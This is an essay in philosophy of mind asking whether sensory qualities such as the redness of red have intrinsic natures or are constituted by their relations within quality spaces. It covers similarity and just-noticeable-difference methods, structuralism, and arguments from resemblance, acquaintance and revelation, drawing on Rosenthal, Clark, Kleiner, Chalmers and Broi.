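# Do sensory qualities have intrinsic natures, or are they fixed by their relations alone?

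## Sensory qualities and quality spaces

A sensory quality is the property that gives a sensory state its distinctive character, making it a state of red, of sweetness, of middle C or of pain. Some authors call these properties "mental qualities", and others call them "qualia" (singular "quale"). They belong to the states of perceivers, not to the objects they perceive. The word "red" therefore refers to two different properties, the colour of a tomato's skin and the quality of the state in someone who sees it.

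Qualities resemble one another to different degrees. Red is more like orange than like green or blue. Middle C is closer in pitch to the D beside it than to the G above, and a faint ache is closer in strength to a moderate one than to agony. Philosophers disagree about how much these relations explain. Red may be the quality it is because of its relations to orange, green and the rest, or it may have a nature of its own that these relations don't fully capture. Stating the disagreement properly requires a way to represent the relations, usually a quality space.

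A quality space is an ordering of the qualities of one sense in which nearer points stand for more similar qualities. The best-developed example is the space of colours, whose dimensions are hue, saturation (how vivid the colour is) and brightness. *Modeling Mental Qualities* (Lee, 2021) describes the standard model, in which qualities and points correspond one to one. Researchers have proposed similar models for pain, hearing and smell. In *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2023) trace attempts to represent experience mathematically back to at least 1860.

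### Two ways to build the space

The obvious method is to ask people how similar things are. *Quality space computations for consciousness* (Fleming and Shea, 2024) describes tasks in which participants rate how alike two stimuli are, pick the odd one out of three, or choose the reference images most similar to a target. With N stimuli, the answers fill a table of N rows and N columns, with an entry for every pair. Multidimensional scaling then turns the table into a map by arranging N points, in as few dimensions as will do, so that the distances between them match the entries as closely as possible. Only these distances carry information, and the map's orientation and position are arbitrary. Participants usually judge the stimuli, such as coloured chips, and researchers take their answers as a guide to how the experiences resemble one another.

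The other method, which demands less of the participant, uses just noticeable differences (JNDs). A JND is the smallest physical difference between two stimuli that a perceiver can detect. Because people's answers vary from trial to trial, experimenters set a statistical threshold. For example, they might count two stimuli as different for a participant who reports a difference on half the trials.

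Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, shows how to build a whole space from such steps. An experimenter starts with any stimulus, such as a tone at middle C, and raises its frequency by tiny amounts until the listener just notices a change. The new tone is a neighbour of the original. The experimenter repeats this from each neighbour, in every direction in which the sound can vary, and reaches an edge of the space when a change produces a sound the listener cannot hear. The number of steps between two stimuli measures how far apart they lie. The same method works for colours, odours, tastes and stimuli that cause pain.

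To get from this map of stimuli to a map of qualities, Rosenthal needs the further premise that a perceiver can tell two stimuli apart only if they produce states with different qualities. A map of all the stimuli that a person can discriminate by one sense is then also a map of that person's qualities for that sense. The map covers one person at one time, because the ability to discriminate differs between people and changes over time. It is also built up locally, because each quality is placed as the property that lets the perceiver distinguish some stimulus from its just noticeably different neighbours, whereas multidimensional scaling places each point by its relations to all the others. The method also separates the senses, since no tone is just noticeably different from a colour. No physical adjustment brings the two close enough for a perceiver to confuse them.

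Rosenthal prefers this laborious procedure for its objectivity, by which he means the greatest possible reliability from one observer to another. An experimenter can present the same stimulus twice and know that it is the same, but nobody has that kind of control over a quality. To check whether a red chip gives a participant exactly the same quality today as it did yesterday, one could only ask the participant to introspect, which is the judgement in doubt, or test what the participant can discriminate, which brings one back to JNDs. Rosenthal also offers some evidence that introspection is less reliable, citing work by Arend and Reeves (1986) and by Cornelissen and Brenner (1995) in which people matched colours more slowly and less accurately when asked to match how the colours looked than when asked to match the property of the object.

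He also thinks that judgements of relative similarity soon become unclear. Orange is plainly more like red than like green. But is red more like turquoise or forest green? Without a general account of relative similarity, he says, it is unclear even how to think about the question. And an animal that cannot report similarities can still learn to respond differently to two stimuli.

These are good reasons to want a check on introspective reports, but JNDs have problems too. Rosenthal grants that constructing a space one JND at a time would take far too long, and he accepts multidimensional scaling as a practical shortcut. The JND space is therefore a theoretical standard for maps that researchers draw by quicker methods. Nelson Goodman showed that JNDs can also be asymmetric. If they are defined in terms of matching, one sample can be just noticeably different from a second without the second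 being just noticeably different from the first. Rosenthal treats this as the kind of irregularity found in any very fine measurement.

Holger Lyre has a more basic objection, which is that JNDs yield pairwise judgments, and these do not put experiences in order. Rosenthal replies that a subjective appearance of red consists in things seeming as they do when one sees something red, so the order among the stimuli carries over to the appearances. That reply will satisfy only those who already accept his account of appearance.

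On either method, points may be too precise to represent some qualities. Lee observes that an object which looks crimson in the centre of the visual field may look merely red at the edge, with no particular shade. No single point in the colour space represents that imprecise quality, so he proposes using regions instead. Points are still adequate for most of the dispute about the nature of qualities.

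### Four hues on a map

Suppose a participant compares four hues, with the results below. The numbers are invented, and a larger number means that two hues are less alike. Such numbers could come from either ratings or counts of JNDs.

| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| **Yellow** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| **Green** | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| **Blue** | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

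These entries obey the three rules that Kleiner and Ludwig set out for a distance. Each hue is at distance zero from itself and from no other hue. The distance from red to green is the same as from green to red. The direct distance between two hues is never greater than the distance by way of a third. For example, red to green is 5, while red to green by way of yellow is 3 + 4 = 7.

We can draw the map by putting red anywhere and yellow 3 units to its right. Green must be 5 units from red and 4 from yellow, and since 3² + 4² = 5², it must go directly above or below yellow. Both positions fit the table, so we can choose the one above. Blue must be 4 units from red, 5 from yellow and 3 from green, so it can only go directly above red. The four colours form a rectangle whose diagonals are 5 units long.

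```
blue ----- 3 ----- green
 |                   |
 4                   4
 |                   |
red  ----- 3 ----- yellow
```

Kleiner and Ludwig argue that a distance function, strictly understood, cannot be part of experience. Its values are real numbers, which mathematicians construct from infinite sequences of fractions, and nothing in an experience of colour corresponds to such sequences. People do seem to experience one colour as less similar to a reference colour than another is. The table gives such an order with red as the reference. Green is less similar to red than blue is, and blue is less similar to red than yellow is. Kleiner and Ludwig leave it to experiment whether this relation is always transitive, that is, whether the first colour is always less similar to the reference than the third when the first is less similar than the second and the second is less similar than the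 third.

If we remove the colour names, four points remain, with six distances among them. This is an example of a structure, a pattern of relations over some items that describes the items only by how they relate to one another. Kleiner and Ludwig take a slightly fuller definition from mathematical logic, in which a structure consists of one or more sets, called its domains, together with relations or functions on those sets. In the example, the domains are the set of hues and the set of real numbers, and the function assigns a number to each pair of hues. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, points out that philosophers who think structure fixes its items tend to use "structure" for the relations and functions alone.

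The four hues can be matched to four wooden pegs set in a board at the corners of a rectangle measuring 3 centimetres by 4. Red goes with the peg at the bottom left, yellow with the one at the bottom right, and so on around the rectangle. Each hue has its own peg, no peg is left over, and the distance between any two hues in units equals the distance between their pegs in centimetres. This matching is an isomorphism, which is a one-to-one matching of two sets that preserves the stated relations in both directions. The hues and the pegs have the same distance structure but very little else in common.

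An automorphism is an isomorphism of a structure with itself. The rectangle has four, including the one that leaves every hue where it is. Reflecting the rectangle from left to right swaps red with yellow and blue with green. Reflecting it from top to bottom swaps red with blue and yellow with green. Rotating it by half a turn swaps red with green and yellow with blue. All four preserve the six distances between hues, while the other twenty ways of rearranging the hues do not. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) uses the automorphisms of a colour space to describe how freely one may choose labels for the colours.

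The automorphisms matter because they show when a place in the structure belongs to only one item. In the rectangle, every hue lies 3 units from one hue, 4 from another and 5 from the last, so a description using only distances fits all four equally well. This symmetry depends on the particular distances chosen. If blue moves up until it lies 8 units from red, its distances from green and yellow become 5 and about 8.5. No two hues then have the same set of distances, and the only remaining automorphism is the one that leaves every hue in place.

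### Qualities and consciousness

Rosenthal builds his space of qualities without asking what the perceiver is conscious of, because he and some other theorists distinguish having a quality from being aware of it. On higher-order theories of consciousness, a mental state is conscious when one is aware of being in it, so a state could have the quality red without the person noticing. In support, Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, cites experiments in which participants guess the colours of masked stimuli with better than 80 per cent accuracy while reporting that they see no such stimuli. He also describes an experiment by Diana Raffman, whose participants judged neighbouring colour patches to be the same although the wavelengths differed slightly. Yet when they adjusted a disk to match the patches, their settings more or less followed the wavelengths. One objection is that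 visual processing without any mental quality explains such results, and Ian Phillips denies that genuine perception ever occurs unconsciously. Rosenthal answers that if such processing could explain unconscious discrimination, it could also explain conscious discrimination, and conscious qualities would then have no role. That would be a problem for his opponents, but it does not by itself show that unconscious states have qualities.

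### The two rival views

One can use these tools without deciding what a quality is. Fleming and Shea distinguish the existence of quality spaces from structuralism, the metaphysical claim that an experience's relations to other experiences make it the type of experience it is. Lee and Fink note in *Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness* that someone can deny that consciousness is only structure and still think that science should study its structure.

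The intrinsic view is that there is more to a sensory quality's nature than its relations to other things. On this view, red really is more similar to orange than to green, but a complete account of such relations would still leave out part of what red is.

On the purely relational view, a quality's place in a structure of relations wholly determines which quality it is, so there is no fact about what red is beyond how it relates to everything else in that structure.

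## What it means for a quality to be intrinsic or relational

Both views are easy to confuse with weaker claims that use the same words. *Structure*, for example, has several meanings. *Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025) uses it largely interchangeably with "functional", "relational" and "quantitative", and contrasts all of these with the intrinsic nature of things. But a property can be relational without being functional, and it can be both structural and intrinsic. Someone who treats these words as equivalent may accept a modest claim about how to study colour and think it settles what colour is.

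### Describing, telling apart and constituting

Philosophers often say that relations "individuate" qualities, which could mean any of three things. The first is that we can describe red by its relations, for example as closer to orange than to blue. The second is that these relations distinguish red from every other colour, because no other colour has exactly the same ones. The third is that they constitute red, so that being red consists in having those relations and nothing else. The purely relational view is a claim of the third kind, and it doesn't follow from the first two even if both are true.

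Relations can distinguish a thing from others without making it what it is, as chemical elements show. An element's atomic number is the number of protons in each of its atoms, which is 29 for copper, 47 for silver and 79 for gold. Copper and silver differ by 18, silver and gold by 32, and copper and gold by 50. These differences are enough to distinguish the three elements, since only gold differs from the other two by 32 and 50. But being gold consists in having 79 protons per atom, not in differing from silver and copper by those amounts. Zinc, cadmium and mercury, with atomic numbers of 30, 48 and 80, also differ by 18, 32 and 50, so mercury is related to zinc and cadmium as gold is to copper and silver.

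A defender of the purely relational view could object that three elements are too few. If we add hydrogen, which has one proton, to both groups, gold differs from it by 78 and mercury by 79, so the patterns no longer match. Likewise, red's place should be its place among all the colours, not just a few. This demand is reasonable, but meeting it only makes the description better at telling elements apart. Gold still differs from hydrogen by 78 because of how many protons each has, not the other way round. The two views disagree about whether colours are like elements in this respect.

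Kleiner draws a related distinction between structural and structuralist approaches. A structural approach uses mathematical structure to describe experience. This commits a researcher to very little, because in mathematics even a set of qualities with no relations among them counts as a structure. A structuralist approach also assumes that every item has a unique location in the structure, which is equivalent to saying that the structure's only automorphism is the one that leaves every item in place. Most spaces that scientists use don't meet this condition. Rotating a flat plane, for example, preserves all the distances between its points.

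Kleiner's condition is a good test of whether relations distinguish items, but it can't show that relations constitute those items. Copper, silver and gold meet the condition, since any rearrangement of the three changes some of the differences between them. Kleiner also writes that if intrinsic properties exist, this simply means that the structure has other automorphisms. The three elements are a counterexample, because each has its own proton number as well as a unique location in the structure.

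The purely relational view still needs unique locations. In his undergraduate thesis, *Structuralist Qualia*, Van Houten (2014) gives an example he credits to John Hawthorne and Dustin Locke. Suppose that property A produces C, property B also produces C, and A and B together produce D. A and B must be different properties, because neither produces D alone. Yet apart from their names, they have the same role. Each produces C by itself, and produces D together with another property that also produces C by itself. If a property were nothing more than its role, A and B would be one property. Van Houten therefore no longer uses roles to say when properties are identical, only to say which property in another possible world is the counterpart of a given one.

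Some statements of the relational view could be about either how to tell a quality apart from others or what makes it the quality it is. Kleiner quotes Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, for the idea that specifying what something is requires only stating its location in a structure. If "specifying" means picking something out, this is also true of the elements. The idea conflicts with the intrinsic view only if the location also makes the thing what it is.

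### Intrinsic properties can be structural

A thing has an intrinsic property because of how it is in itself, and an extrinsic property at least partly because of other things. Mass is intrinsic, but weight is extrinsic because it depends on the local pull of gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) introduces the distinction through the work of David Lewis, who observed that perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties wherever they are. A perfect duplicate of an uncle has the same mass as the original, but he isn't an uncle unless he has a niece or nephew of his own.

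Many writers use "relational" as the opposite of "intrinsic", which is a mistake according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some relational properties seem to be intrinsic, such as having longer legs than arms or having a part smaller than the whole. The relation between leg length and arm length holds within a single body, so a duplicate of that body would also have longer legs than arms.

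Kimpton-Nye (2025), in *Algorithmic AI Consciousness*, discusses sphericity, the property of having a surface whose points are all the same distance from a central point, and aromaticity, the property of being a chemical compound that contains a benzene ring. Following Alexander Bird, he explains aromaticity by the arrangement of the molecule's bonds and electrons. Some of the electrons are delocalised, meaning they are spread around the ring instead of staying between two atoms, and their number must equal 4n + 2 for some whole number n (six in benzene, where n is 1).

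Sphericity and aromaticity are both structural, because they depend on how a thing's parts are arranged. They also seem to be intrinsic, because any duplicate of a spherical ball or an aromatic molecule would have the same property. Some philosophers think that an object's shape depends on the curvature of the space around it, which would mean that sphericity isn't intrinsic. And aromaticity isn't purely structural, because it is defined partly in terms of electrons and not only their arrangement. But neither complication shows that intrinsic and structural are opposites.

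Sphericity also has a place in a space of shapes. A sphere is more like an egg than like a cube, just as red is more like orange than like green. These similarities relate the sphere to other shapes, but the equal distances that make it a sphere lie within the object. A quality could similarly have an internal structure that explains its place among other qualities. In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) defend a view of this kind, integrated information theory. On this theory, even the redness of red is an internal structure, though introspection cannot take it apart. They can agree with the intrinsic view that red has a nature beyond its relations to other things, while holding that this nature is only structure.

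How much a structural description can convey depends on which terms it may use. In *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, Chalmers counts logical and mathematical terms as structural, and perhaps also terms for laws, causation, fundamentality and parthood. His *Phenomenal Structuralism* (2012) shows why the choice of terms matters for colour. It represents each colour experience by three numbers between −1 and 1, which give its position on red–green, yellow–blue and brightness axes.

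If the axes are labelled in this way, the numbers plausibly specify exactly which colour a person experiences, but "redness" is not a structural term. If they are labelled only as three axes of colour, (1, 0, 1) could stand for a pure red or, with the first two axes swapped, a pure blue. If they are labelled only as dimensions of some kind of experience, the numbers might describe sounds, though Chalmers adds that some structuralists would reject this last possibility because they think sights and sounds differ in structure. A colour map with labelled axes therefore contains more than structure, so its success in describing red does not yet support the purely relational view.

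### Categorical and dispositional properties

A dispositional property concerns what something would do in certain circumstances. A vase is fragile, for example, if it would shatter when dropped. A categorical property does not consist in any such tendency. A ball tends to roll downhill because it is spherical, but one can say what a sphere is without mentioning rolling.

The distinction between dispositional and categorical properties differs from the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic ones. A perfect duplicate of a fragile vase seems to be fragile too, so fragility is plausibly both dispositional and intrinsic. Being six metres from a tree is extrinsic but not a disposition. Categorical properties can also be structural, as sphericity is.

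Pain is harder to classify. In a paper on whether machines could be conscious, Kimpton-Nye describes a common view that pain is primarily how it feels. On this view, the feeling explains why people pull their hands away from hot surfaces, but pain is not itself the tendency to do so. He therefore calls pain categorical, and adds that it need not have a geometrical definition, as a sphere does.

Someone who agrees with all this could still hold the purely relational view. Being more like an ache than like an itch is not obviously a disposition, so pain could be categorical and still be fixed by its resemblances to other sensations. This is less clear for a quality space built from just noticeable differences, such as Rosenthal's. A quality's place in that space depends on which stimuli a perceiver can tell apart. If that place constitutes the quality, the quality begins to look dispositional.

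Physical properties raise the same question. Some philosophers hold that electric charge is just a set of dispositions, while others think those dispositions must be grounded in a categorical property. If causal terms count as structural, charge is purely structural on the first view. Anyone who argues that qualities are not structural must therefore say whether "structure" includes causes and laws.

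### Relations within and between experiences

A person who looks at a red square on a green wall has an experience whose parts are related to one another. The redness is also related to the orange and blue that the person might have seen instead. Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, call the relations among the parts of one experience "intra-phenomenal" and the relations between different experiences "inter-phenomenal".

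Their main example of relations within an experience is the visual field. Its left and right halves meet along a vertical line through the point where the eyes are fixed, and the whole field includes both. A description of this arrangement omits what the colours are like, because the halves meet along the same line whether one is looking at a red wall or a blue one.

Relations between experiences, by contrast, can place a whole experience, such as seeing a red square, near the experiences that resemble it, but they do not show how its colour and shape combine. Hendren and colleagues therefore propose using both. They attach to each region of the visual field a measure of its qualities, taken from similarity judgements, and specify how the measure for a large region restricts to the smaller regions inside it. This assignment is called a presheaf. It is a sheaf if measures that agree wherever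 regions overlap always combine into exactly one measure for the whole. Hendren and colleagues give impossible figures as a case where this fails, because their parts are consistent with one another but no consistent whole exists.

The purely relational view usually depends on relations between separate experiences. Suppose someone's whole visual field is a uniform red. The experience contains no other color to contrast with the red, and its parts are arranged just as they would be in a uniform green field. If only relations within the experience mattered, nothing would make it red rather than green. A quality space can still assign the two experiences different places, because it includes experiences the person is not having and may never have.

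Researchers sometimes appeal to both sorts of relation at once. The Qualia Structure paradigm studies experiences through people's judgements of similarity. Hendren and colleagues attribute to it the idea that red feels as it does by contrast both with other possible experiences and with other present ones, such as the ticking of a clock. These claims differ, because if the clock stops, the red loses a present contrast but keeps its place in the space of possible colours.

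A relation can be intrinsic to a whole but extrinsic to one of its parts. The contrast between the red square and the green wall is intrinsic to the whole experience, because any duplicate of that experience would contain it, but extrinsic to the red part alone. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues mention the checker-shadow illusion, in which the apparent lighting changes how the squares of a chequerboard look. Such effects show that the surroundings influence which quality a person experiences, but not that the quality consists in its relation to those surroundings, since a different stimulus on a plain background might produce the same quality.

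The paper also illustrates how easily a method can begin to sound like a metaphysical claim. It first measures an experience's quality by its position among other experiences, and then says that the redness of red "is defined in terms of" its relations to other colours. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects through their relations to one another and ignores their internal details. This is a reasonable way to make redness measurable, but it does not imply that red has no internal details.

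### Methodological and ontic structuralism

Lee and Fink distinguish two structuralist claims about consciousness. Methodological structuralism is the claim that scientific methods give us knowledge only of the structural features of consciousness. Ontic structuralism is the claim that structure is all there is to consciousness.

Authors use these names differently. Chalmers, in a note added in 2022, uses "methodological" for the recommendation that science should focus on structural properties, whether or not there are others and whether or not we can know them. Lee and Fink's methodological structuralism is closer to his epistemological version, on which we can know only structural truths through science. He also describes a conceptual version, on which the only true hypotheses we can entertain are structural. In his view, the ontological claim plausibly implies the conceptual one, which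 plausibly implies the epistemological one. None of the reverse implications holds, because there could be non-structural truths that we cannot think about, or that we can think about but cannot know.

Chalmers finds it harder for consciousness than for physics to motivate a limit on what we can know or conceive without also accepting the ontological claim. In physics, whatever lies beneath the structure might be hidden from us, but people seem to know what red is like by seeing it. Lee and Fink's methodological claim partly avoids this difficulty because it concerns only scientific methods, so someone could still know red in another way. Chalmers still doubts that science must exclude non-structural qualities, since researchers could look for the brain activity that accompanies the experience of red. He endorses only the weaker recommendation that structure should be central to the science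 of consciousness.

Kleiner says that ontic structuralism rules out intrinsic properties of experience. This is true if "intrinsic" means "non-structural", but not if an experience can have an internal structure the way a ball or a molecule does. To exclude that possibility, one must add that the relevant structure consists only of relations to other things.

A scientist who maps colours could therefore accept that her methods will only ever reveal structure and still believe that red has a nature of its own. The table applies the definitions above to each claim.

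| Claim | Compatible with the intrinsic view? | Compatible with the purely relational view? |
|---|---|---|
| Quality spaces are a good way to describe qualities | Yes | Yes |
| Every quality has a unique place in its quality space | Yes | Yes, and the view requires it |
| Relations to other qualities constitute each quality | No | Yes |
| Qualities are categorical | Yes | Yes, if the relations are not dispositions |
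| Scientific methods reveal only structure (methodological structuralism) | Yes | Yes |
| Structure is all there is to consciousness (ontic structuralism) | Only if a quality's own nature is an internal structure | Yes |
| Qualities have a non-structural nature | Yes | No |

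## Arguments that similar things must have natures of their own

Two arguments for the intrinsic view start from ordinary facts about experience and need no premises about physics or about people whose colour experiences are swapped. The first starts from the fact that qualities resemble each other, and the second from the fact that people who have seen red seem to know what red is.

### The argument from resemblance

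Red is more like orange than like green, and it is natural to explain this by what the three colours are each like. Some philosophers build the explanation into their definition of qualities. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, quotes Sydney Shoemaker's account of qualia as the features of sense experiences "in virtue of having which they resemble and differ from each other". But if the colours explain the resemblances, the resemblances cannot also be what makes each colour the colour it is. The argument runs as follows:

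1. Red resembles orange more than it resembles green.
2. It does so because of what red, orange and green are each like.
3. No fact explains itself.
4. So what red is like does not consist in its resembling orange more than green.

The same reasoning applies to red's other resemblances, so if the argument works, red has a nature beyond all of them.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that the colours explain their resemblance. This makes resemblance what philosophers call an internal relation, one that holds because of what the related things are. Broi's *Revelation and Phenomenal Relations* defines a relation R between X and Y as internal if and only if X has some feature F essentially, Y has some feature G essentially, and the facts that X has F and Y has G together ground the fact that R holds between them. To ground a fact is to make it obtain in a way that explains it. The difference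 in atomic number between gold and silver is internal in this sense, with their proton numbers as F and G. Being to the left of something is not internal, because a patch of red in the top left of the visual field would be the same red anywhere else.

Broi's main reason for taking resemblance among colours to be internal is that it seems necessary. A shade that was no more like orange than like green would not be red. He thinks that anyone who admits this will find it hard to deny that the resemblance holds because of what the colours are.

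However, a thing's necessary features need not be part of its essence (what makes it the thing it is). Broi repeats an example from Kit Fine in which Socrates necessarily belongs to the set whose only member is Socrates, but belonging to that set is not part of what makes him Socrates. So red may have to resemble orange because each has a nature that guarantees the resemblance, or because resembling orange is part of being red. The argument from resemblance assumes the first explanation.

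### Are colours like positions in a number series?

Being the number 3 seems to consist in coming third after 0 in a series where every number has exactly one successor. It would be odd to suppose that 3 has its place in the series because of some nature of its own. Mathematicians can construct such a series from sets in more than one way. In one construction, 3 is the set whose only member is 2, and in another it is the set whose members are 0, 1 and 2. The arithmetic is the same either way, and there seems little point in asking which set is really 3.

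Broi borrows a stronger notion of an internal relation from Anna Marmodoro and David Yates, and it fits this case. On their notion, the relation is essential to the things it relates. If resemblance among colours is internal in this way, the argument from resemblance reverses the order of explanation. Resembling orange would be part of what it is to be red, rather than a result of what red already is.

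Unlike numbers, experiences of red happen to particular people at particular times, often when nobody nearby is experiencing orange. Something about each experience must make it an experience of red and not of green. A relationalist can answer by separating a position from its occupant. Third place in a queue is purely a matter of order, but whoever stands there has a height and a weight. In the same way, a brain state could occupy red's position while the quality is just the position. But brain states also resemble one another because of what each is like, and a defender of the intrinsic view may ask why the quality should be the position and not the feature of the occupant that puts it there. The number analogy does not answer this question, because arithmetic requires no reference to occupants.

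Resemblance also seems to be a different sort of relation from coming next in a series. Two things usually resemble each other in some respect, and that respect is a feature they share. A red square resembles a red circle in colour and a green square in shape. Byrne and Hilbert (2008), in *Basic sensible qualities and the structure of appearance*, discuss the idea that some qualities are basic and the others are built from them. If red is an ingredient of orange, that explains their resemblance in the way the argument from resemblance requires. This explanation works less well for loudness, because a quiet sound does not seem to be an ingredient of a loud one.

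To say that two things are similar, we need to specify in what respect, and this causes trouble for both sides. Davies (2014), in *The Inscrutability of Colour Similarity*, follows W. V. Quine and David Lewis in pointing out that similarity depends heavily on context. Dennett raises a related problem for Shoemaker's definition. Some of Dennett's visual experiences are alike in making him think about going to bed, and he can discover this likeness by introspection, so he asks why it isn't a likeness in quality. Defenders of intrinsic natures need to say which resemblances those natures explain. Relationalists also need to say which similarities count, since a colour has no definite place among the others until this is settled.

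### Clark's case against intrinsic qualities

The philosopher Austen Clark accepts that colours resemble one another necessarily and concludes that they have no intrinsic natures. His argument in *A Theory of Sentience* (2000) begins with differences between people. When experimenters show observers an array of greenish chips and ask for a green that is neither yellowish nor bluish, each observer reliably picks the same chip, but different observers pick different chips. One person's pure green looks bluish to another, so no chip or mixture of wavelengths defines pure green for everyone. Yet for each person with normal colour vision, some stimulus looks pure green, and that green stands in the same relations to the person's other colours.

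Clark concludes that a definition of a colour quality can mention only its similarities to others. Orange would be something like a reddish yellow, as similar to red as to yellow, and more similar to either than to turquoise. He compares this to anatomy, where the shape of a thigh bone varies from person to person and we identify it by its position in the skeleton. But anatomists can also study what a thigh bone is made of, which suggests a gap in the argument. Variation between observers shows that stimuli do not define colours, but it does not show that only similarity could.

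Clark also argues directly that qualities only seem intrinsic. The weight of a bag of groceries seems to belong to the bag alone, yet the bag would become lighter if someone removed the Earth's core. He thinks shades of grey are similar. In 1948 Hans Wallach projected a disc of light onto a screen and surrounded it with a ring of light from a second projector. Making the ring brighter made the disc look darker, although the light in the disc stayed the same. Wallach also showed observers two such displays and asked them to adjust one disc until it matched the other. One disc could reflect up to ten times as much light as the other and still look the same grey, as long as the ratio of the disc's light to the ring's was about the same in both displays. Black depends on contrast too. A television screen looks grey when it is off, but when it is on, a hat in the picture can look black because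 the set adds light elsewhere on the screen.

These results don't show that grey is fixed by its relations to other qualities, because Wallach's ratio holds between two amounts of light in one scene. As with the checker-shadow illusion, the grey an observer sees might also depend on the surroundings without consisting in a relation to them.

Clark's discussion of hue comes closer to supporting his view. According to opponent-process theory, the visual system registers hue on two axes, one running from red through grey to green and the other from yellow through grey to blue. Clark compares orange, which has red and yellow components, to a north-easterly heading, and he infers that a person who could not see green could not see red either. Joseph Levine had objected that someone might have only reddish experiences. Clark agrees that our concepts allow this, but says that the best theory of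 colour vision rules it out. But the theory describes which capacities come together in human vision, and this does not show that seeing red consists in a relation to seeing green. A thermometer that can register 30 degrees can also register 20, but being at 30 degrees does not consist in a relation to being at 20.

Clark gives a further, more general argument from the way sense organs work. One type of cone in the retina responds best to light with a wavelength of about 430 nanometres, and perhaps half as strongly to light at 480. Doubling the intensity of the light at 480 produces the same response as the light at 430, so the cone's response alone doesn't distinguish a change of wavelength from a change of intensity. The nervous system can separate the two only by comparing cones of different types. Clark infers that after the first stages, sensory systems process only relations, and that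 it is hard to see how an intrinsic property could account for the quality of any experience. But the property that the cones fail to register is an intrinsic property of the light, and the brain state that results from the comparison could still have intrinsic properties of its own.

His last argument uses resemblance to reach the opposite conclusion. If orange were an intrinsic property, he says, it could not necessitate any of its relations, so its similarity to red and yellow would be an accident of how our vision works. The same orange could then have looked most like blue. Since that seems absurd, he concludes that orange is not intrinsic.

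This is false of intrinsic properties in general, since the proton numbers of gold and silver are intrinsic to their atoms and necessarily differ. The argument is stronger against a nature with no parts or magnitude. If red is just a simple quality and orange is another, it is hard to say what about them guarantees that they are alike.

Clark's own theory may supply something more substantial. He expects scientists eventually to identify the qualities of sensations with neural properties, such as levels on the opponent axes, though he stresses that they had not yet done so in 2000. Sensations of red and orange would then be alike because of the levels in each, so the levels would explain what the argument from resemblance says natures explain. David Chalmers had complained that such methods do not explain the intrinsic nature of colour experience, and Clark replies that there is no such nature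 to explain. Clark is right if an intrinsic nature must be something beyond brain activity, but the argument from resemblance doesn't require that. People who believe in a further nature usually do so because they think they have been aware of it in experience.

### Acquaintance and revelation

Someone who sees a red wall seems to learn what red is like just by looking at it. Philosophers call this direct awareness of a thing "acquaintance". One argument for the intrinsic view is that seeing red shows us what red is without showing us how it is related to orange, green and blue. If so, what red is does not consist in those relations.

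Frank Jackson's story of Mary illustrates the argument. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Clark adds that before her release she could even calculate how far a new stimulus lies from the examples another person calls red, in that person's quality space. If red were only a position in that space, it may seem she would have had nothing left to learn.

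Clark replies that Mary gains a new way to identify something she already knew about. Suppose we receive messages from a distant planet that use words for left and right, clockwise and anticlockwise, and east and west. The messages define each of these words by the others, so we cannot work out which one means "left". A traveller there could find out as soon as someone held up a hand and named it. Clark thinks the traveller would not discover a strange new kind of fact. He thinks the same of Mary when someone points to a sample and tells her it is red, although she can now recognise red at a glance instead of by calculation.

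This is a good account of how Mary learns to use the word "red", but it is less clear that it covers everything she learns. The traveller has always had hands and already knows what left and right are, but lacks the translation. Mary has never experienced anything like red, which is why her case seemed to support acquaintance.

Even if Mary does learn something more when she sees a red apple, it may not concern her experience. *Colour and the Problem of Consciousness* raises the question of why she should learn about herself rather than about the apple's redness. Anyone who uses her story to argue that experiences have intrinsic qualities needs to answer this question.

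The conclusion of the argument from acquaintance also doesn't follow from its premises. A person can feel the weight of a bag of groceries without noticing that the weight depends on the Earth. Clark thinks that qualities may likewise be relational even though we don't experience them that way. To rule this out, a defender of acquaintance has to claim that experience shows us the whole of what red is.

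This claim is called the thesis of revelation. Mark Johnston introduced the name in 1992 in a discussion of colours. In his example, if the thesis is true, an ordinary visual experience of canary yellow fully reveals the colour's intrinsic nature. Broi discusses a version about the qualities of experience, which says that the essence of a quality is presented to a person every time she experiences it. He takes this to mean that under ideal conditions, with enough attention and the right concepts, she could learn every essential fact about the quality. Revelation in this sense does not imply that people are good at describing their experiences, since they may be inattentive or lack the words.

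### Broi's argument against revelation

Revelation would close the gap in the argument from acquaintance, but Broi argues that it conflicts with the idea behind the argument from resemblance, which is that colours resemble each other because of their essences. If that idea is right, the essences of colours must include whatever grounds the resemblances. If revelation is also true, a single experience of a colour must present that ground. Broi considers two accounts of the ground and argues that a single experience would not present it on either account.

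On the partial-identity account, two qualities are alike because they share components, as orange and red might share an element of red. Broi thinks it unclear whether an experience of orange really presents red, and he finds the account much less plausible for degrees of loudness or brightness. One can extend the account to these degrees by borrowing a proposal about mass, which its proponents compare to Russian dolls. On this proposal, the property of having a mass of 10 grams contains the property of having a mass of 9 grams, which in turn contains every smaller one. A loud sound would similarly contain all lesser degrees of loudness, and a bright colour all lesser degrees of brightness. But someone who attends to one bright patch is not aware of dimmer brightnesses inside it. The account also implies that the experience contains the lower degrees but not the higher ones, and nothing in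 the experience seems to match this asymmetry.

On the quality-space account, qualities resemble one another because of their locations in the space. Broi argues that a location makes no sense apart from the space it belongs to. Saying that a colour has 85 per cent brightness, for example, places it on a scale with higher and lower degrees. If a colour's essence includes its location and experience reveals the whole essence, then a person who had seen only one shade of red could in principle work out the other colours and how they are related. Paul Boghossian and David Velleman had similarly objected in 1991 that on such a proposal "to see one color is, in a sense, to see them all". Most people would say that they see only one colour in a uniformly red patch and learn nothing from it about the others.

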